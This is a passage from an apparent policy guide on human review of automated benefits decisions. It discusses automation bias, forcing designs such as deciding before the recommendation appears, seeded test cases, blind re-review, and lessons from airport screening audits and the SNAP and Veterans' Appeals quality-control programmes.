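Supporters of selective review can point to the families it helps, since three errors a day adds up to about 750 a year. A family that has lost its rent money gains little from knowing that someone glanced at its file. The 300 claimants also lose less than it seems, because the alternative is a skim that misses five errors out of six. The office can also tell them that software made the decision, so they know to ask for a person to review it.

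However, the 300 files still contain 2.4 errors a day, or about 600 a year, and the people affected may have something in common. A risk model is trained on errors that somebody found. If the office has seldom discovered mistakes about, say, households with a lodger, the model will rate those households as safe, nobody will read their files, and the mistakes will stay undiscovered. A reviewer who opens every file might notice them. Claimants may also reasonably object to a machine deciding their case alone, even correctly, because no person has considered whether the rules fit their circumstances. And if the files contain health information, the office may not be allowed to automate the decisions at all.

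The argument for selective review depends heavily on the quality of the ranking. If the top 100 files hold 40% of the errors, selective review catches only about one more error a day than skimming, which seems a small gain for losing 300 human decisions. But skimming preserves those decisions only if a minute is long enough to weigh the evidence in each file. It may be long enough for a claim with one payslip. For most of the others, skimming would catch fewer errors without giving claimants much of a human decision.

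More staff would remove most of the conflict. Reading the other 300 files carefully takes 1,200 minutes, which requires nearly three more reviewers, and catches another 1.9 errors at about ten hours each. That is much more time per error than for the top 100, but still less than the 33 hours of harm that a wrong refusal causes a family in the earlier example.

### Deciding before the recommendation appears

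The office can also change when the reviewer sees the recommendation. Designs that interrupt a quick, habitual response are called *cognitive forcing functions*, and checklists in medicine and aviation are older examples. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

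In one forcing design, participants chose an answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either worked without AI or saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of the AI's confidence. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

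| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct on all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. It did not improve their overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, the share of correct answers when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled out most of the gain.

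This would be a serious problem in an office where only 2% of recommendations are wrong. With the same changes, the reviewer would catch about 1.5 more errors a day but wrongly reject about 20 more correct recommendations. The calculation is crude, because people behave differently when errors are rare, and benefits staff know more about their subject than online participants know about carbohydrates. Even so, the result is a good reason to use forcing first on the riskiest cases, where there are more errors to catch.

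The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. Buçinca and colleagues do cite earlier research in which people decided better if they saw the AI's recommendation after making their own choice. The designs differ greatly in how much time they take:

- Deciding first is the slowest. In the training-day example, the reviewer took six minutes to decide a file unaided and two to look at it again, a pace of about 52 files a day.
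- A 30-second wait on all 400 files adds up to 3 hours and 20 minutes. The reviewer can read the payslips during the wait, but can also look out of the window.
- A button costs almost nothing, and a reviewer who is behind will probably press it immediately.

An office could try having reviewers enter the household's weekly income before they see the recommendation, which would take less time than deciding the whole case first. The software would then show any difference from its own figure. This would expose a misread payslip, but not a mistake about who belongs to the household.

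Users may dislike these designs, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but did not trust or like them significantly less. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is clearer evidence of a trade-off. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, also warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. Managers should therefore be careful about choosing a screen based on reviewers' preferences.

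Forcing also helped some people more than others. All participants became better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But only those who said they enjoyed hard thinking became reliably better at the complete answer, which also required choosing the best replacement. Their score on those meals rose from 2% to 11%, while the score for the rest rose from 3% to about 6%.

### Making each check cheaper

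An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors if it makes checking much easier, as it did in the difficult mazes described earlier. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) draws the same lesson for government offices and adds that reviewers need a reason to check. Many reviewers who have to meet a quota don't have a reason to check.

The meal experiment shows how an explanation can fail. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and the estimated carbohydrate reduction for each replacement. Someone could spot the mistake only by comparing the list with the photograph and noticing what was missing. The figures were about the replacements, so they could look sensible even though the AI had chosen the wrong ingredient to replace.

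For a benefits file, the useful explanation may be a picture of the payslip, with the relevant number highlighted, next to the figure that the software read from it. Suppose this cuts a three-minute check to 30 seconds and still finds 80% of errors. A check is then worthwhile for the reviewer if a missed error would cause them at least 31 minutes or so of trouble, down from about 188, and checking all 400 files takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. The 80% assumption holds only for misread figures, though, because a highlighted payslip won't prompt the reviewer to open the letter saying that the job has ended.

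### Adding a second reader

A second person could also read each of the 100 riskiest files without seeing the first reader's decision. This would take another 400 minutes, nearly a full day's work. The value of the second reading depends on what happens when the two readers disagree. Suppose each reader catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct recommendations, and that their mistakes are independent.

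| Who can overturn a recommendation | Errors caught (of 5.6) | False overrides (of 94.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A single reader | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Either of two readers | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| Two readers who agree | 3.6 | 0.2 |

The office could instead have a senior colleague settle disagreements, which should give better results than either rule but takes a third person's time.

At best, the second reader catches another 0.9 errors. The same 400 minutes would be enough for careful review of 100 of the remaining files, which would catch about 0.6 errors if they were evenly spread. A second reading is the better use of the time only if it catches more than about 57% of the errors the first reader missed. This may be too much to expect when both readers are looking at the same smudged payslip or have misunderstood the same rule. A second reader who also sees the software's recommendation is even more likely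 to repeat the first reader's mistake.

### Equal effort to accept and reject

Whatever the caseload, rejecting a recommendation should take about as much work as accepting it. Otherwise, an unsure reviewer has a reason to approve. The emissions experiment suggested this effect when participants had to type in corrections.

The UK Home Office tool Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends cases for immigration staff to act on. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests. According to the group's account, *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that officials with targets and backlogs will rubber-stamp recommendations because accepting them is less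 work.

The Home Office told the ICO that staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable recommendations and have no targets for how many they accept or reject, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) on a request for information about the tool. Accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because someone still has to enter it in the main casework system. That extra step could make accepting more work than rejecting. The notice doesn't mention the two differences that Privacy International describes. The ICO was ruling on what the department had to disclose, and it accepted the Home Office's description without testing how staff used the tool.

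An office that wants to equalise the effort could require a written reason for acceptances too. At 20 seconds each, 392 of them would take more than two hours of the invented reviewer's day, and reviewers would soon write a stock phrase such as "evidence considered" for most of them. Dropping reasons altogether would save time, but claimants need to know why the office refused them, and the people who maintain the software need to know what it got wrong.

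A better rule is to require a reason for every refusal of benefit, whether or not the software recommended it. If 80 of the day's 400 decisions are refusals and each reason takes a minute, writing them takes 80 minutes. A reviewer who agrees with a recommended refusal then has to write as much as one who refuses a claim against the software's advice, and every refused claimant gets an explanation. The rule makes paying easier than refusing, so the office should use it only if it considers a wrong refusal worse than a wrong payment.

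## How to audit a human review process

An office that has changed its caseload, screens or training needs to check whether its reviewers now catch more errors. It can't tell from its ordinary log, which doesn't record the correct decision for each case. An audit determines the correct decision for some of those cases. The auditor states a standard, collects records, measures the catch rate, looks for the causes of missed errors, corrects the wrong decisions and reports the results.

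The ICO's *Human review*, part of its AI audit toolkit, is a checklist for much of this work. Under the checklist, organisations should log each override with the reason for it, write down a sampling method and sample size, set accuracy targets and tolerances, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and report test results to senior management. However, its tests mainly cover the software's output, and it does not mention a catch rate, so an office has to extend the same plan to its reviewers' decisions.

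### State the standard

Before opening any files, the auditor needs to know what counts as an error and how many errors the office will accept. The office may ignore small differences from the correct award. In the 2024 financial year, auditors of SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, counted a payment as wrong only if it was off by more than $56, according to Chohlas-Wood.

The invented office might require its reviewer to catch at least 70% of wrong recommendations and to reject no more than 1% of correct ones. With 8 errors in 400 cases a day, a reviewer who just met both limits would correct 5.6 recommendations and wrongly reject 3.9, leaving slightly fewer errors than the software alone. The office should set these limits in advance, because otherwise it can always choose a standard that its reviewers have already met.

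A *compliance review* checks whether the process, as practised, meets the law and the organisation's own rules. It covers much of the ICO's checklist, including reviewers' qualifications, training, independence and ability to influence senior managers. If a contractor does the reviewing, the organisation should also check that reviews happen at the right stage and as instructed. The organisation still has to measure the catch rate separately.

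### Collect the records

An auditor who wants to reconstruct a decision needs at least the following.

| What the record holds | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The evidence shown on the screen, and any documents the reviewer could open | Whether a careful reviewer could have found the error |
| The version of the software | Which other cases the same fault may have affected |
| The recommendation, with any score or explanation | Whether the software was wrong, and how it presented its answer |
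| The times when the reviewer opened the case, saw the recommendation and decided | Whether the reviewer had time to read the file, and whether they could have formed a view first |
| The action taken, by whom, and any amount awarded | What the reviewer changed |
| The reason | Which facts and rules the reviewer relied on |

The record has to preserve the evidence as it stood at the time of the decision. If a letter arrives the day after a refusal and the system simply adds it to the file, an auditor may later blame the reviewer for ignoring the letter.

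Auditors can't find missed errors from a log of overrides alone, because every missed error is a decision the reviewer approved. A separate item in the ICO's toolkit covers this by calling for a log of human review decisions and what the reviewer considered in making them.

An auditor can use review times and override rates to decide where to look first, but not to establish a catch rate, as the Polish and insurance cases showed. These figures are more useful when the office assigns cases to reviewers at random. Suppose one reviewer then overrides 0.2% of recommendations and another 3%, each over thousands of cases. Because their files were alike, the difference must come from the reviewers, and their rates of wrong decisions must add up to at least about 2.8%. The auditor still has to open files to find out which reviewer is wrong more often.

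### Seeded cases

A *seeded case* is a case with a known right answer that the auditor places in the queue to test the reviewer. For example, the auditor might take a closed file, change the names and attach a recommendation that the documents contradict. Reviewers should know that the office does this but not which cases are seeded, and the office must ensure that no seeded case leads to a real payment or letter. The ICO suggests a similar exercise, called mystery shopping, that uses deliberately misleading information. Its description is hard to follow, but the exercise seems intended to test whether reviewers disagree with the software when they should.

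If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, the measured catch rate is 80%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true rates that would fit the result) runs from about 67% to 89%, so the reviewer may still fall short of the 70% standard. Catching 160 of 200 would narrow the interval to between 74% and 85%.

Seeding also raises error prevalence, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. The next table applies the earlier signal-detection model, in which a reviewer with a *d'* of 2 tries to make as few mistakes as possible.

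| Seeded errors added per day | Days needed for 50 | Share of the queue that is wrong | Expected catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.0% | 17% |
| 1 | 50 | 2.2% | 19% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2% | 24% |
| 50 | 1 | 12.9% | 52% |

An auditor who seeded all 50 cases in one day could report a catch rate of 52% for a reviewer who normally catches 17%. Seeding one case a day avoids most of this distortion but takes ten working weeks. Real reviewers may need time to notice that errors have become more common, so the one-day jump in catch rate would probably be smaller than the model predicts.

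Planted cases can also help reviewers catch errors, though perhaps only errors that resemble the planted ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare letter among similar shapes. Adding trials that always contained the letter, and showing the students afterwards where it was, helped them find it in the ordinary trials. A second experiment used two possible letters. When every added trial contained the same one, students became better at finding that letter but not the other.

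The added trials made up between a sixth and a quarter of all trials, far more than one seeded case in 401, and a letter is much simpler than a benefits file. Still, an office that seeds only misread payslips may train its reviewers to look for misread payslips. Their catch rate would then be higher on seeded cases than on other errors. To avoid this, the office should match the seeded errors to the mix of errors that reviewers miss in real cases, which it has to discover by another method.

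### The evidence from airport screening

Airports seed test cases on a much larger scale. With *threat image projection*, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines added an item to 2.9% of bags.

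The researchers compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projected items also found more real ones, after allowing for the difficulty of the covert tests. However, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones. The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners or tracking one screener over time, but they overstate how many real threats a screener would detect. One likely reason is that some projected images look artificial. In earlier research at another airport, screeners judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic.

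Buser and colleagues also worked out how many tests each screener needed. Around 100 in six months gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. That is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 tests on average. A benefits office that gave each reviewer one seeded case per working day would need most of a year to reach that number, although its exact requirement would depend on how much its reviewers differed.

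Scores at the airport rose over the four years, and as more screeners approached the maximum, the test distinguished between them less well. The researchers could not tell whether screeners had improved or had begun to recognise the images. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average score nears 90%. An office that reuses its seeded files will have the same problem sooner, since a reviewer may remember an unusual family.

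The study had no usable count of false alarms, so the comparison with covert tests is incomplete. A screener who reports more bags will do better in both the study and the covert tests without being better at telling bombs from harmless items. A benefits office can check for the same problem by having someone compare every override with the full file, which takes little time when there are only a few overrides a day.

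### Blind re-review of approvals

In a *blind re-review*, a second person decides a case without seeing the machine's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. This method finds the office's actual errors, including kinds that nobody thought to seed. It also takes longer. At six minutes a file, the pace of unaided decisions in the training-day example, re-reviewing 300 files takes 30 hours.

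Hiding the software's recommendation from the second reviewer is essential. Spurthi Tallam, writing in the Hindustan Times, describes a controlled study in which crowdworkers labelled text with or without suggestions from an AI. The suggestions moved their answers closer to the AI's, so the AI appeared to perform better when the researchers later scored it against those answers. An office that showed the recommendation to its second reviewer would likewise overestimate both the software and the first reviewer.

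Auditing a small sample of approvals can miss poor reviewing, because most approvals are correct whatever the reviewer does. A reviewer who catches 17% of the day's 8 errors lets through about 6.6 of them among roughly 398 approvals, so about 1.7% of the approvals are wrong. If an auditor checks a random sample of 100 approvals, the chance of finding no errors is about 18% (0.983^100), even though the reviewer misses about five out of six.

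Even if auditors find no errors in a sample of 300 approvals, they can conclude only that fewer than about 1% of approvals are wrong. (When a sample of *n* contains no errors, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*.) In the invented office, 1% of approvals is 4 wrong decisions a day, so the reviewer could still be missing half the errors.

To estimate a catch rate, the auditor must combine the re-review with a check of the overrides. Suppose that in a month of 20 working days the reviewer approves 7,960 recommendations and overrides 40. The auditor finds that 28 of the overrides were right. In a random sample of 600 approvals, 10 turn out to be wrong, which implies about 133 wrong approvals among all 7,960. The estimated catch rate is therefore 28 out of 161 errors, or 17%. Because the estimate depends on just 10 errors in the sample, the true rate could be from about 10% to 30%.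 The estimate is imprecise and took 60 hours of work, but it is clearly below the standard of 70%.

The second person also makes mistakes. If they wrongly reject 5% of correct decisions, they will raise about 30 false alarms across the 600 files, alongside the 10 real errors. An auditor who counted every disagreement as a missed error would make the first reviewer look several times worse than they are. A third person should settle each disagreement from the complete evidence, without knowing which reviewer gave which answer. This still won't find errors that both reviewers missed.

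### What two reviewers can show

Some of those errors can be estimated from how far two people's findings overlap. Suppose two reviewers separately examine the same set of cases. One finds 30 genuine errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If that is also their catch rate for errors in general, their 24 finds are 60% of the total, which must be 40. The general formula is

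*total* = (*found by the first* × *found by the second*) / *found by both*

The two lists contain 36 different errors, so by this estimate 4 remain undiscovered.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is just as likely to find errors the first one missed as errors the first one found. In practice, both will probably find the obvious errors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. If there are 20 further errors in files where nobody scanned the decisive document, neither reviewer can find them, so the estimate stays at 40 while the true total is 60. The first reviewer's catch rate is then 50%, not the 75% that the formula implies. If the two reviewers specialise in different documents, the overlap may instead be too small and the estimate too high. The estimate is best used as a warning that errors remain, because even careful reviewers can miss the same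 errors.

Agreement between reviewers is even less informative. Two reviewers who each overrode 2% of recommendations at random would agree on 96% of cases, and two who approved everything would agree on every case. High agreement can also come from a shared misunderstanding, as in calibration sessions.

### Choosing which cases to check

Complaints and appeals are worth investigating, but they make a poor sample. Suppose 5 of the day's 8 errors are wrong refusals and 3 are wrong payments. If one in five of the people wrongly refused complains, and nobody complains about a wrong payment, the office will hear about only one of the 8 errors. The audit would also miss the claimants least able to object. The proportion of appeals that succeed, however, can be much higher than the overall error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

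Sampling only successful applicants also misleads auditors. In the ICO's recruitment findings, managers gave most of their attention to high-scoring candidates, so an auditor who checked only those who got through would see careful review every time. Few rejected candidates would know enough to complain.

An office should draw a separate random sample from each kind of outcome. If 80 of every 400 decisions are refusals, a simple random sample of 300 will contain only about 60 refusals. The auditor could instead take 150 refusals and 150 payments, then weight the results by each outcome's share of all decisions. If 6 of the refusals and 1 of the payments are wrong, the overall error rate is about 1.3%. Dividing 7 by 300 would give 2.3%, which is too high because refusals are overrepresented in the sample.

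### Causes, corrections and the report

SNAP's auditors record the element of the case where each error occurred and what caused it. If a caseworker enters a wage incorrectly, the element is "wages and salaries" and the cause is data entry. If the agency overlooks housing costs that the household reported, the element and cause are both different. The invented office could record the same two things and add a third about the review, such as whether the reviewer opened the document that settled the case. Counting errors this way shows whether they share a cause that the office can fix, which a catch rate alone does not show.

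The office should immediately correct every wrong decision in the sample. The 10 wrong approvals in the month's audit affect 10 households, some of which may be waiting for rent money. The estimated 123 other wrong approvals are in files nobody has re-read, so the office also has to decide how far to extend the search.

The report to senior managers should give the catch rate and the false override rate separately, each with its sample size and margin of error, alongside the number of decisions corrected. It should also name someone responsible for each change and set a date for checking it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, testified that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) did not track whether anyone had carried out the recommendations from its covert tests of airport security.

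### Who should audit, and what targets do

The person who sets the caseload and the company that supplied the software both have an interest in a good result, which can bias an audit they run. At TSA, an independent contractor's tests indicated that the agency's own covert tests had probably overstated how well its screeners performed. GAO's follow-up report, *Aviation Security*, covered tests up to March 2018 and still recommended steps to improve the quality of results from tests that airports ran themselves.

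Hiring outsiders does not guarantee strictness, however. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that pass rates in screeners' annual proficiency tests fell in 2010, when TSA stopped using an outside contractor to assess them. Officials attributed the fall to their own staff scoring the tests less flexibly. Who chooses and pays the auditors, and whether they lose anything by reporting a failure, matters more than whether they are employees. An internal auditor who reports to the board may be freer to report failures than a consultant hoping for next year's contract. Outsiders also need someone who knows the benefit rules, or they will mistake unusual decisions for wrong ones.

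Setting a target can make a measure misleading, even when the auditor is honest. If the office requires its reviewer, who currently overrides 2 cases a day, to override 3%, or 12 a day, the reviewer may pick the other 10 arbitrarily. They would then catch one more error about every six days but wrongly change nearly ten correct decisions every day. The log would look better even though claimants were worse off. A reviewer can meet a minimum review time just as easily, by leaving a file open. Penalties can do similar damage by discouraging overrides. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO's view in 2019 was that reviewers must be confident they will not be penalised for overriding the software.

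An office is better off using these figures to choose files for closer examination than to set pay or rank reviewers. A combination of measures, such as the catch rate on seeded errors, the accuracy of overrides and the results of blind re-review, is harder to game than a single one. But a reviewer's score on any of them may be mostly chance until it covers a few hundred cases.

The records needed for an audit also let managers watch staff closely. It is hard to audit reviews without records of how long they took and which documents were opened, because these show whether a reviewer could have considered the evidence. Webcam footage and keystroke counts add little. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people improved their detection of targets overall but did not reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. An office should tell reviewers what it records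 and why, and keep the data no longer than the audit requires.

Reviewers may need the same protection as claimants if software also assesses their work. The ICO's *What do we need to do if we use monitoring tools* explains that the rules on solely automated decisions apply to monitoring workers. A system that automatically suspended anyone with a low score on seeded cases could fall under those rules, and the office would then have to let the reviewer obtain human intervention.

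### Whether audits have improved decisions

The best test of an established audit programme comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over US veterans' benefits. Its judges had no machine recommendations, so the evidence covers auditing but not automation bias. For about 15 years, staff attorneys checked a random 5% to 10% of draft decisions. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out.

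*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compares checked and unchecked decisions in nearly 600,000 cases. Cases were selected for checking at random, so the two groups were comparable. Checking made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed, or to how often the court overturned a decision or sent it back. Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme's design was probably the reason, because the Board also used the checks to produce an accuracy figure, and finding more errors would have lowered it.

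The Board reported accuracy of 91% to 95%. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). That proportion is not the error rate for all the decisions the team passed, because the veterans who appeal are not a random sample. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* avoids this problem by comparing the team's and the court's findings on the same decisions. The team found inadequate reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did.

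A team that passes 94 of every 100 drafts can improve at most 6, which helps explain why the programme achieved so little. The programme might still have made all the judges more careful, since any draft could be picked for checking. Comparing randomly checked decisions with unchecked ones could not detect this effect, because it would have improved both groups alike. But the court sent back a high share of appealed decisions, so there is little reason to think the effect was large.

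Four years later the programme had many of the same weaknesses. In *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony on behalf of the GAO, Curda (2023) reports that the team counted only errors it considered "undebatable" and that judges could ignore its advice. The Board had lost data needed to verify its accuracy rates for two of four years, and had not fully analysed the causes of its most common errors. It checked about 300 drafts a month, enough to estimate the monthly accuracy rate to within about five percentage points, but the estimate was of little use because the team's definition of an error left out much of what the court objected to.

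SNAP's quality control avoids some of these faults. Every month, state auditors take a random sample of households receiving benefits, re-examine their files, interview them again and collect new evidence, so they can find errors that don't appear in the original file. The federal government publishes the results and requires any state with an error rate of 6% or more to submit a plan to correct the root causes (US Department of Agriculture, 2025).

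Even so, the national error rate has not fallen over the long run. It was a little over 7% in 2019, according to RFD-TV's *USDA’s yearly SNAP error rates slightly dip*, and 10.93% in the 2024 financial year. The USDA (2026) reports 10.62% for 2025, and Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025* lists only ten states below 6%. Accurate measurement and compulsory improvement plans were therefore not enough to keep errors down. The audits may still have helped, because the rate might have risen further without them, and there is no comparable unaudited programme to measure them against.

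From October 2027, states with high error rates will face a charge, which gives them a much stronger reason to reduce errors. The APHSA (2026), an association of state and local human services agencies, points out that the 2025 results mostly predate the law that introduced this charge, so they can't show whether it will work. The charge may also make states more tempted to count errors leniently, since state auditors check for errors and some states could owe hundreds of millions of dollars. Because the sample contains only households that receive benefits, a state could lower its payment error rate without reducing the number of people it wrongly refuses.

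### When the review fails the audit

The cause of the missed errors should determine what the office does next.

| What the audit finds | First response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers rarely open the decisive document because they have no time | Cut the number of cases per reviewer |
| Reviewers open it but apply the wrong rule or make the wrong comparison | Retrain them and test them again |
| Reviewers decide correctly until they see the recommendation | Show it only after they have recorded their own view |
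| The decisive evidence is not in the file | Collect it before anyone decides |
| The software makes serious errors that reviewers cannot reliably catch | Stop using it for those cases |

One missed case is rarely a good reason to act against a reviewer. According to the GAO's 2016 report, American airport screeners who fail to detect an item in a covert test must leave that duty immediately and retrain before they return. That may be sensible when the item is a bomb. In a benefits office, a reviewer who meets the 70% standard can still miss three seeded errors in ten, so the same rule would repeatedly remove people who were doing the job as required.

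The office also has to reopen past decisions, starting where errors are most common and most harmful. In the month's audit, about 133 errors got through. Suppose three-quarters of them are in the quarter of files with handwritten payslips. Re-reading those 2,000 files takes 200 hours and, if the readers find every error, corrects about 100 decisions, or one every two hours. Re-reading the other 6,000 files takes 600 hours and corrects about 33, or one every 18 hours. Even 18 hours is less than the 33 hours of harm that a wrong refusal did to a family in the earlier example, though the office may need months to find the staff. The record of software versions can shorten the search if the fault began with a particular update. If the fault lies with a single "rogue" reviewer, the ICO expects, in its toolkit, that the organisation can re-review and overturn that person's decisions.

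Stopping the software takes preparation. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as a manual or partly manual process, and on how long to use it while developers fix the fault. In the invented office, one person deciding claims without the software at six minutes each would finish 70 a day, leaving another 330 undecided. To keep up, the office would need six people who still knew how to calculate an award.

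The software may be good even if the human review fails. If 98% of its recommendations are right and the reviewer adds nothing, replacing the software with rushed manual decisions could make the results worse. Where the law allows, the office might instead automate openly, as described earlier, and move the reviewer to the cases people dispute.

Whichever course it takes, the office should test the repaired process on a new random sample before returning to full volume. Checking the original sample again would show only that someone had corrected those files.
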